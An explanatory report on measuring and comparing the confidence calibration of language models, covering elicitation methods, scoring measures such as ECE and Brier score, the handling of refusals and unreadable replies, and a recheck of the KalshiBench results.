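# Calibration of frontier language models: what comparisons across models and benchmarks show about overconfidence in weaker systems

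## What calibration is and why models are compared on it

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is in their answers and how often those answers are right. A person is well calibrated if 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. If only 70% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are right, the person is underconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research by meteorologists and psychologists, uses these figures. The definition applies only to a set of answers. One false statement made with 70% confidence doesn't show that a person is poorly calibrated, but ten thousand such statements of which only 25 are true do.

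Researchers now put the same question to language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. For example, MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, and TriviaQA has 95,956 factual questions with free-text answers. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the share of questions it answers correctly.

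The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one, which gives its stated confidence. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked for an answer and a rating on a scale where "0 means completely uncertain and 100 means absolutely certain". Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for the probability of being right, as a number from 0 to 1. Another measure, which doesn't require asking, is the token probability, the probability that the model internally assigns to the next piece of text, such as the letter of an answer option. It may differ from the number the model writes down. In both cases "confidence" means a number, and the calculations are the same whether or not anything like a feeling of certainty lies behind it.

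### Ten questions and four invented models

Suppose four models answer the same ten questions. Each column heading describes the confidence figures that the model gives.

| Question | Always 100 | 60 or 20 | Always 40 | 100 or 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, 100 | right, 60 | right, 40 | right, 100 |
| 2 | right, 100 | right, 60 | right, 40 | right, 100 |
| 3 | right, 100 | right, 60 | right, 40 | right, 100 |
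| 4 | right, 100 | wrong, 60 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| 5 | right, 100 | wrong, 60 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| 6 | right, 100 | right, 20 | right, 40 | right, 100 |
| 7 | right, 100 | wrong, 20 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| 8 | right, 100 | wrong, 20 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| 9 | wrong, 100 | wrong, 20 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| 10 | wrong, 100 | wrong, 20 | wrong, 40 | wrong, 90 |
| **Accuracy** | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
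| **Mean confidence** | 100 | 40 | 40 | 94 |
| **Overconfidence** | +20 | 0 | 0 | +54 |

The always-100 model is by far the most accurate of the four, but it is badly calibrated because it gives all ten answers as certain and two are wrong. The 60-or-20 model gets most of the questions wrong, yet its calibration is perfect. Three of its five answers at 60% confidence are right (60%), and one of its five answers at 20% confidence is right (20%). A model's accuracy therefore does not determine how well calibrated it is.

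The bottom row is mean confidence minus accuracy, a measure that Michael and colleagues adopted from psychology. A positive result means overconfidence, and a negative result means underconfidence. If the always-100 model had instead given every answer a confidence of 60, its result would have been minus 20.

The last three models give the same right and wrong answers and differ only in their confidence figures. The always-40 model is as well calibrated as the 60-or-20 model, since 40% of its answers at 40 are right, but its figures don't show which four are right. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned of this problem in people under training, since someone who always gives the overall success rate as their confidence has excellent calibration but conveys no information. The always-40 model lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The 100-or-90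 model has perfect discrimination, because every right answer has a confidence of 100 and every wrong one 90, but its calibration is very poor, since none of the six answers it gives at 90 is right. The 60-or-20 model's discrimination is between those two. Of the 24 ways to pair one of its right answers with one of its wrong ones, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 and the lower in two, and the other ten are ties.

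Ten questions can illustrate the terms, but they are far too few to judge a model's calibration. In preliminary simulations, Lichtenstein and colleagues considered a hypothetical person who says 20% when the correct probability is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. Even on a test of 100 questions, this person could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated.

### What rides on the match

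Calibration matters when someone acts on a model's stated confidence. Suppose a firm sends any answer with a confidence of 90 or more straight to the customer and has a person check the rest. All ten of the always-100 model's answers go out unchecked, and two are wrong. All ten of the 100-or-90 model's answers also go out unchecked, and six are wrong. Every answer from the 60-or-20 and always-40 models goes to the checker, which is slow but keeps unchecked errors from reaching the customer.

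Lowering the bar to 50 lets through five answers from the 60-or-20 model. Two of them are wrong, which matches the 40% error rate that a confidence of 60 implies. The always-40 model still sends every answer to the checker, and no bar could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A bar of 95 would catch every mistake by the 100-or-90 model, but nobody who takes a 90 at face value would think to set it there. Finding that bar requires an answer key, which isn't available in ordinary use.

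Any system that uses a model's output has to decide when to rely on it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle-detection network has low confidence, and a diagnostic system that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. With language models, the fallback may be another model. A cheaper model answers the questions on which its confidence is high and passes the rest to a more expensive one, and the saving depends on how well its confidence matches how often it is right. Michael and colleagues add the example of an autonomous system that must not act when it is too uncertain. They also note that poor calibration may lead users to trust faulty answers or doubt sound ones.

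Lichtenstein and colleagues cite work by von Winterfeldt and Edwards which found that fairly large errors in a probability make little difference to the expected gain in most real decisions. They saw two kinds of exception. The first is a decision with a sharp threshold. If one treatment is better above a 40% chance of a disease and another is better below it, a doctor who says 45% when 35% would be correct picks the wrong treatment. The second is a decision with enormous stakes. Their example was a safety study of nuclear power that relied on estimated ranges at several levels of the analysis, where the errors compound instead of cancelling if every range is too narrow.

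This is also why people compare calibration across models. Answers given with 90% confidence may be correct much more often from one model than from another, and anyone who switches models but keeps the old confidence threshold changes the error rate without meaning to. Ghosh and Panday want calibration to be a primary criterion in choosing a model, alongside accuracy.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

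The study of calibration began with weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, proposed that every prediction carry a number showing how sure the forecaster was, and he reported the outcomes of 1,951 predictions. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the predictions he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, those of "normal probability" 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. His labels separated more reliable predictions from less reliable ones fairly well, but we can't tell whether he was well calibrated, because a label like "doubtful" doesn't give a percentage to compare with the outcomes.

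By the mid-twentieth century, forecasters at the US Weather Bureau were assigning probabilities to rain. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 forecasts by their stated probability and counted how often it rained. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. Brier also proposed a penalty based on the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Under this penalty, a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a number other than an honest estimate. Brier wrote that anyone who tried to beat it by forecasting only zeros and ones was "fooling nobody but himself". The penalty is still used today and is known as the Brier score.

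Forecasters seem to have improved with practice. In the bureau's nationwide figures for April 1967 to March 1968, forecasts for the nearest period were off by an average of three percentage points. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed this accuracy to the years forecasters had spent working with probabilities.

Ordinary people did much worse when psychologists asked them questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and then how likely their answer was to be right. Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most such tasks, but the amount depended heavily on the questions. Across 16 experiments that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had run with two-option questions, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty, so they were overconfident on hard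 questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

Two of their comparisons tested whether more competent people are better calibrated. In one, psychology graduate students answered 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. They got 76% right on both halves, and their calibration was no better in their own field. In the other, graduate students and ordinary volunteers answered sets of questions matched so that both groups got the same share right. The graduate students were at most slightly better calibrated. Being an expert or a stronger student therefore made little difference to calibration when the success rate was equal.

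Research from 2005 found that neural networks, the family of programs to which language models belong, were typically well calibrated on questions with two possible answers. Machine learning researchers took up calibration in earnest in 2017, when Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on images in 100 categories. They measured confidence as the probability a network computed for the category it chose, since these networks could not state anything in words. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate but overconfident, with average confidence well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the most recent image models were among the best calibrated, and concluded that a network's architecture mattered a great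 deal. Neither result establishes a rule about accuracy and calibration that applies to other kinds of model.

### The claim about weaker models

In the social psychology study *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how well they had done. On a 20-question logic test, the lowest-scoring quarter of students guessed that they had 14.2 right but had 9.6, an overestimate of 23 percentage points. The top quarter guessed 14.0 but had 16.9, an underestimate of 14.5 points. The bottom group placed themselves at the 62nd percentile, when their scores put them at the 12th. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to get an answer right are often the same skills needed to recognise a wrong one, but whether the pattern reflects psychology or a statistical artefact has been disputed ever since.

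Dunning told Discover Magazine, in *People Can Overestimate Their Abilities, Something Known as the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, that the lowest scorers were less confident than the top scorers but wildly overconfident for how they had done. The effect concerns the gap between confidence and performance, though popular retellings tend to turn it into the claim that the ignorant are the most confident.

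Applied to language models, the Dunning-Kruger effect would mean that weaker models, those less accurate on the questions at hand, are more overconfident. Ghosh and Panday tested whether they are. If they are, confidence figures would be least reliable in the models that make the most mistakes. The analogy is loose, though. Kruger and Dunning's students judged their test as a whole and ranked themselves against classmates, whereas a model in these studies typically gives a number for each question, and the researchers take the average.

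The claim that weaker systems are more overconfident can mean two things. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), a study of programming questions, distinguishes them. The first is that a single model is more overconfident in the subjects where it does badly, such as a rare programming language. The second is that when several models are each averaged over all subjects, the models that do badly are more overconfident. In both cases, overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy.

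Models can be more overconfident in their weaker subjects even when weaker models are not more overconfident overall. Suppose a strong model gets 90% of history questions and 60% of chemistry questions right, with 90% confidence throughout, while a weak model gets 70% and 40% right, with 60% confidence throughout. Both are more overconfident in chemistry, their worse subject. The strong model's confidence is 30 points above its accuracy in chemistry and equal to it in history, while the weak model's is 20 points above in chemistry and 10 points below in history. Yet averaged over both subjects, the strong model is overconfident by 15 points and the weak one by only 5.

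Comparing calibration across subjects shows a model's users where to distrust it, while comparing it across models helps people choose between them. The comparison across models demands more of the experiment because every model must be given the same questions and the same request for a confidence figure. Otherwise, a difference in method will be mistaken for a difference between models.

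## Collecting answers and confidence figures

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in one of four ways. They can ask the model for a number, read its token probabilities, ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or let the model decline to answer and record when it does. The choice of method can change which model ranks highest in a comparison.

### Asking for a number

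Researchers can ask any model that follows instructions to state its confidence, including commercial models that return only text. The model can give its answer and confidence in one reply, or give its confidence in response to a second message. On multiple-choice questions, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1.

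The confidence figures that models state cluster near the top of the scale, so they do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten replies per question from each of three small open models on a set of maths problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether right or wrong.

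A model's confidence figure also depends on how the answer is written. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five open models ready-made answers and asked only for the probability that each was right. TriviaQA accepts several versions of most answers. Supplying the dataset's main version instead of the first alternative on its list raised confidence by 11 points, although both were correct. Replacing another model's wrong answer with the correct one raised confidence by only about 6 points.

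### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter takes the model's probabilities for the option letters at the point where the answer begins and rescales them to add up to 1. Free-text answers usually run to several tokens. Multiplying their probabilities would penalise long answers, so Kim and Kang took the geometric mean. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, that is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6.

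Open models, which anyone can download and run, give researchers access to token probabilities, but commercial developers often withhold them. Michael and colleagues got none from OpenAI's o3 and nothing usable from DeepSeek's models. GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned zero to any answer option missing from those five. Comparisons that include the leading commercial models therefore usually can't use token probabilities.

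Even where token probabilities are available, they are a poor measure of confidence if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, whatever the chance that C is right. Michael and colleagues had asked their models to reason before answering, and they judged that this compromised their planned comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

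### Agreement between repeated answers

The third method needs no access to the model's internals. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked a model each question ten times, used another language model to decide which answers meant the same thing, and took the most common answer. If seven of the ten replies agreed, the confidence was 70%. Doubling the replies to 20 did not meaningfully change the calibration of ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5).

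Agreement among repeated replies can serve as a confidence figure for any model whose replies vary, but it depends on the settings that control how much they vary. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so ten replies will be nearly identical and agreement will be close to 100% on every question. Tian and colleagues kept each developer's default settings, which cut off the less likely continuations for Claude but not for the GPT models. This difference would tend to raise agreement for Claude.

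Agreement between replies also fails as a measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the agreement figures for GPT-4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.445, while the same method gave 0.078 on ordinary trivia. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0.445 means a gap of about 45 percentage points. Generating ten replies also takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

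### Letting the model decline

Every chat model can say "I don't know", which is also a kind of confidence figure, though a crude one with only two values. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer from what it has. The questions ask about invented people or things, events after the model's training, very obscure facts, or details missing from a supplied document. They sorted the replies of 14 models into those that declined, those that hedged, and unqualified answers that were right or wrong.

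In a separate message they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, but they scored calibration only on the unqualified answers. Declining already counted in their measure of restraint, and they didn't want to count it twice. This choice is sensible, but it means each model's calibration score covers a different set of questions, the ones it answered without qualification.

Models sometimes decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models for particular words from well-known books. OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini 2.5 models often refused, mostly on copyright grounds. Anthropic's models and the newer Gemini 3 models almost never refused and reported low confidence instead. Counting the refusals as uncertainty would mostly have recorded copyright objections as a lack of knowledge.

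*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes a Refusal Index that requires two passes over the question set, which takes about as much compute as asking for a confidence figure in a second message. Asking each question many times to estimate how often a model refuses it takes much more compute.

### Does asking beat token probabilities?

Tian and colleagues are usually cited in support of asking a model to state its confidence. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Meta's Llama 2, and found that the stated number was usually better calibrated than the model's own probabilities. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's ECE was 0.068 for stated confidence and 0.140 for the probabilities, and GPT-4's was 0.024 against 0.078. But on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, Claude 1's stated confidence was less well calibrated than its probabilities (0.265 against 0.216), and Llama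 2 improved less consistently than the other models.

Most of the models were closed and gave no token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the probabilities in these results from agreement among ten replies, as described above. The results therefore show only that, for the chat models of 2023, asking a model for its confidence worked better than measuring agreement among its replies.

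Later studies differ on which confidence measure works best. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues that found token probabilities better on less common questions, and one by Xiong and colleagues that found agreement better than stated confidence. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, though the caveat about written reasoning applies.

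Kim and Kang's own experiment suggests why the results conflict. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 pairings in all. In each pairing, they kept the model's answers, stated confidence and right-or-wrong labels fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

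This change moved the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.287 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.304. In 8 of the 20 pairings, it reversed which method was better. It also changed how token probability ranked the answers. A right answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 57% of the time after the bare question and 76% of the time in the original prompt. For stated confidence, the figure was 70%.

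In these models, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.433, compared with about 0.31 for token probabilities in either position. Tian and colleagues' result therefore doesn't hold for recent small open models. Kim and Kang didn't test closed models or models that reason before answering, so it is still unclear whether the result holds for most of the systems people now use. Studies that compare models should use one method throughout and publish the full prompt.

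### Wording and scale

Even with the method fixed, small changes in the request affect measured calibration. Tian and colleagues asked ChatGPT for its confidence on the SciQ questions. Its ECE was 0.340 when it gave one answer and then a probability in a second message, 0.234 when it gave both in one reply, and 0.065 when it listed four guesses with a probability for each. GPT-4's ECE was 0.201 with the same one-reply request, so rewording the request changed ChatGPT's error far more than replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 did.

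Models also round the confidence figures they give. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death. In that test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The share for individual models ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 100% for Claude Haiku 3. Fewer than 1% of token probabilities were multiples of 5%.

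Rounding to the nearest five shifts a confidence figure by at most 2.5 points, which has little effect. Repeating the same few numbers is more serious. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those.

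Dai and Wang then changed the scale. They converted every figure to a common range with the formula (figure − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value), so a 19 on a scale from 0 to 20 counts as 0.95. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 lowered the ECE of all six models by two to four points, while the share of right answers hardly changed. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60, with 60 labelled "no confidence", made calibration worse. GPT-5.2's ECE doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, because the models' figures stayed near the top of the scale instead of spreading over the new range.

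When asked to state their confidence on an unusual scale from 3 to 38, models gave many figures well outside those limits. The share of such replies ranged from 9% for GPT-5.2 to 21% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

These experiments are good evidence about scales because they compare each model with itself, but they are weaker evidence about how good each model is. In Dai and Wang's tests, GPT-5.2 got only 78% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which OpenAI had reported 92% for the much older GPT-4 in 2023. The set-up or the grading probably lowered the models' scores, and lower scores make a model look more overconfident.

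A confidence scale from 0 to 20 is worth trying, but it matters more to use the same scale for every model and to report how often each value occurs. If almost all of a model's answers are given at 95% or 100% confidence, its ECE shows very little about how accurate the model is when its confidence is in the 60s or 70s.

### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no usable answer or confidence figure because the model refuses, runs out of space, or writes "moderately confident" instead of a number. The share of such replies can be large, and it varies widely between models. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway models' yes-or-no judgments, 7% of 84,088 replies were unreadable. The share was 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

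The easiest option is to drop such replies. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), a study of whether longer reasoning makes models overconfident, kept only 574 of 1,368 replies, or 42%. It warns that these may come from questions on which the model was relatively confident, which would exaggerate overconfidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues warn of the opposite effect, that dropping refusals makes models that refuse the hard questions look better than they are.

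Both can be right. Suppose a model answers 80 questions with a mean confidence of 90% and gets 80% of them right, which makes it overconfident by 10 points. Suppose it also refuses 20 harder questions, and would have got 30% of those right.

- If its confidence on them would have been 60, the full set gives a mean confidence of 84 and an accuracy of 70%. The true overconfidence is 14 points, and dropping the refusals makes the model look better than it is.
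- If its confidence on them would have been 30, the full set gives a mean confidence of 78 and the same accuracy. The true overconfidence is 8 points, and dropping the refusals makes the model look worse.

The direction of the bias depends on the missing confidence figures and may differ between the conditions being compared. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* notes that longer replies are more likely to contain a readable confidence figure, so its long-reasoning and no-reasoning results may cover different questions.

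Michael and colleagues also dropped unreadable replies, along with 54 in which the model said "maybe" or that it wasn't sure, and kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer. This allows the models to be compared on the same questions, but it cut a set of 230 logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, to 86, and a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions to 2,503. The remaining questions depend mostly on the model with the most failures, so adding one unreliable model to the study would change every model's scores.

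When a model refused a ConfidenceBench question, ffrench-Constant and colleagues recorded a random answer with 25% confidence, because each question has four options. This keeps every question in the score and removes the incentive to refuse hard ones. But a random answer at 25% confidence is, on average, perfectly calibrated, so the 20 refusals in the example above would add nothing to the model's overall overconfidence, which would fall to 8 points.

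Refusing to answer can improve or worsen a model's Brier score, where lower is better. A refusal counted as a guess at 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that overall, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Doing so would have nearly halved the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was 0.367, but worsened that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 0.103.

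Filling in unreadable replies with extreme values at least shows how much they could change the result. *AMEL* recalculated its main result twice, first with every unreadable reply set to favour the finding and then with all of them set against it. Neither extreme is likely, but the true result lies between them. The range is narrow when few replies are missing, but when a quarter are missing it may be too wide to rank the models.

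Software that extracts confidence figures sometimes fills in missing ones without anyone noticing. Kim and Kang's program looked for a number after the word "Probability" and, if it found none, took the first number between 0 and 1 anywhere in the reply. It used this fallback in 331 of 19,604 cases. Kim and Kang reported this, repeated the analysis without those cases and got nearly the same result. An atlas of 33 models' confidence also contains values supplied by the parser.

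### KalshiBench

A misread confidence figure does more damage than a missing one, because nothing marks it as faulty. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade on the outcomes of future events. Topics included sport, politics and company news. All the questions closed after 1 October 2025, by which time the training data of all five models had ended, so no model could have memorised the outcomes. Nel drew 300 questions at random, and 121 turned out "yes".

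Each model had to reason about the question, answer "yes" or "no", and give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". These answers and confidence figures were the published results.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8 | 0.227 | 0.120 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4 | 0.347 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7 | 0.346 | 0.297 |
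| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 80.1 | 0.433 | 0.395 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7 | 0.339 | 0.284 |

Nel reported that GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had the worst calibration, with an ECE more than three times Claude's. It also cost the most, about $30 against $12 for Claude. Its highest confidence group contained 104 answers with a mean confidence of 95.9%, but only 33.7% of them were correct, a gap of 62 points. Nel concluded that extended reasoning makes calibration worse.

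### Rechecking the headline

On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who is right only a third of the time when nearly certain would do better by reversing every such forecast. This is odd enough that we checked the counts, using our own recalculation from Nel's published tables.

- GPT-5.2 answered "yes" 43 + 26 = 69 times and "no" 78 + 153 = 231 times.
- It was right 43 + 153 = 196 times out of 300, or 65.3%.
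- Its confidence figure was below 50 only once.

The figures are far more likely to be GPT-5.2's confidence in whichever answer it gave than the probability of "yes", which the prompt asked for. If they were the probability of "yes", then GPT-5.2 answered "no" at least 230 times while rating "yes" at 50% or more. The prompt was confusing because, just after asking for confidence in "yes", it told the model to be calibrated, so that when 70% confident it would be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in one's own answer.

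Nel's calculation treated the figures as the probability of "yes" and compared them with how often the outcome was "yes". The "accuracy" column in the table of confidence groups confirms this. For GPT-5.2, multiplying each group's "accuracy" by its size and adding the results gives 0 + 18 + 24 + 20 + 24 + 35 = 121. This is the number of questions that turned out "yes", whereas the model answered 196 questions correctly.

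GPT-5.2's confidence figures averaged 79.8 overall, and the outcome was "yes" 40.3% of the time. Because the average figure exceeded the share of "yes" outcomes in every group, the published ECE is the difference between the two overall values, 79.8 − 40.3 = 39.5 points, or 0.395.

If the figures mean confidence in the model's own answer, GPT-5.2's overconfidence is 14.8 points, its mean confidence of 80.1 minus its accuracy of 65.3. Nel's calculation of that mean counts the single low figure, a 3, as 97% confidence in "no". On the same reading, the gap in the highest-confidence group is about 24 points instead of 62, because Nel reports elsewhere that GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of answers given with confidence above 90, and so right on 72.3%.

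The same check works for the other models. If a model followed the prompt, it should have given about as many figures below 50 as "no" answers.

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50 | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | +4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | +9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | +12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 231 | 1 | +14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | +16.0 |

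Only Claude mostly followed the prompt. The three models between the extremes seem to have mixed the two meanings, so their published ECEs and Brier scores are also unreliable. (The published groups leave out three of Qwen3's figures and one of DeepSeek's, too few to matter.) The last column, Nel's mean confidence, is more reliable because it appears to count a figure of 10 as 90% confidence in "no", and a "no" given with a figure of 90 also counts as 90, so both readings usually lead to the same number. It could still be wrong for a model that answered "no" and gave a figure of 40 to mean 40% confidence in that answer.

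Claude Opus 4.5 still has the smallest gap, and all five models are still overconfident on average. GPT-5.2 is no longer last, but its gap of 14.8 points is too close to Qwen3's 16.0 to rank the two on 300 questions. Claude's lead over DeepSeek is less than five points and could also be partly due to chance, since each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly three points.

The conclusion about reasoning loses most of its support. The three models Nel lists as reasoning models have the three largest gaps, but they come from three different companies, and no model was tested both with and without extended reasoning. Calculating a corrected ECE would require the individual replies, but for GPT-5.2 it can't be lower than about 0.15, because ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy.

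Missing replies are a smaller problem. Kimi-K2's counts add up to 292 instead of 300, so eight replies are missing. It got 196 of the 292 right, or 67.1%. Its second place in accuracy depends on how the other eight are treated. Counting them as wrong lowers its accuracy to 65.3%, level with GPT-5.2, and counting them as right raises it to 68.0%.

### Checks before scoring

None of this rechecking needed the original replies, and anyone running a comparison can do it before computing a single calibration score.

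- **Is every confidence figure within range, and does it mean what the prompt asked?** Look at the lowest figures as well as the impossible ones. Şenol and colleagues told models to report 0 after declining, and 11 of the 14 mostly wrote 1, which is almost nothing on a scale to 100 but complete certainty on a scale to 1. On yes-or-no questions, compare the number of figures below 50 with the number of "no" answers. Asking for "the probability that your answer is correct" avoids the problem.
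- **Is accuracy above chance?** Random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options. On yes-or-no questions, the better yardstick is always giving the more common answer, which would have scored 59.7% on KalshiBench, less than ten points below the best model. A score below chance, like Kimi K2's in Ghosh and Panday's comparison, calls for a look at the raw replies before anyone draws conclusions about overconfidence.
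- **Is accuracy close to the developer's published score on the same benchmark?** Prompts and settings differ, so a few points either way mean little. A shortfall of ten points or more, like GPT-5.2's on GSM8K in Dai and Wang's study, suggests a fault in the prompt, the answer extraction or the grading.
- **What share of replies was unreadable, for each model and each condition?** Count refusals, cut-off replies and missing numbers separately, and count any figure that the software supplied. Then score the results twice, with the missing answers all right and all wrong. If the order of the models changes, the missing replies are deciding the ranking.

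## Scoring calibration, and what each measure leaves out

After cleaning, each reply is reduced to two numbers, a confidence figure and a score of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The common measures of calibration all start from these pairs, but they often rank models differently. The following example shows how, using three invented models that each answer 100 questions.

- Model A always gives a confidence of 95 and gets 80 questions right.
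- Model B gives 90 on 50 questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 50 on the other 50, of which it gets 25 right.
- Model C gives the same answers as model A but always states 80, its own average accuracy.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | +15 points | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
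| Brier score | 0.1825 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| M-ratio, if each question has two options | 0 | about 2 | 0 |

Model C has no calibration error and the best Brier score, but only model B's confidence figures help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In the formulas below, confidence runs from 0 to 1, so 95 is written as 0.95. Answers with the same or similar confidence form a group. For each group, *w* is its share of all answers, *c* is its mean confidence and *q* is the share of its answers that are right. The model's overall accuracy is *a*, and Σ is the sum over all groups.

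### Overconfidence

**Overconfidence = mean confidence − *a***

For model A this is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15, or 15 points. It is the only measure here that shows the direction of the error, and it needs no groups. Medical statisticians call this calculation "calibration in the large", as *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains.

When overconfidence is measured as mean confidence minus accuracy, errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on half its questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in each half. Its measured overconfidence is zero, although its confidence is off by 20 points on both halves. A benchmark that mixes hard and easy questions can hide the hard-easy effect in the same way.

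### Expected calibration error

**ECE = Σ *w* × |*c* − *q*|**

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. Researchers usually form the groups by dividing the confidence scale into ten or fifteen bins of equal width. If Model A has one group with a gap of 0.15, its error is 0.15. If Model B has two groups and both gaps are zero, its error is zero.

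ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so gaps in different groups can't cancel, but an ECE of 0.15 could mean either overconfidence or underconfidence. ECE also leaves out discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as model C does.

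With real confidence figures too, choosing by ECE can mean choosing a method that barely separates right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared eight ways of attaching confidence to the answers of one small open model, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. The confidence figure the model wrote had an ECE of 0.07, among the lowest of the eight, but an AUROC of only 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A small classifier trained to read the model's internal state had a higher ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88.

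The classifier's calibration was also easy to repair. Alves and Vermeersch rescaled its figures without changing their order, which cut its ECE to 0.006 and left its AUROC unchanged. Such rescaling can't improve discrimination, so the model's written figure stayed nearly useless for sorting answers. Rescaling also requires graded answers similar to those the model will give in use.

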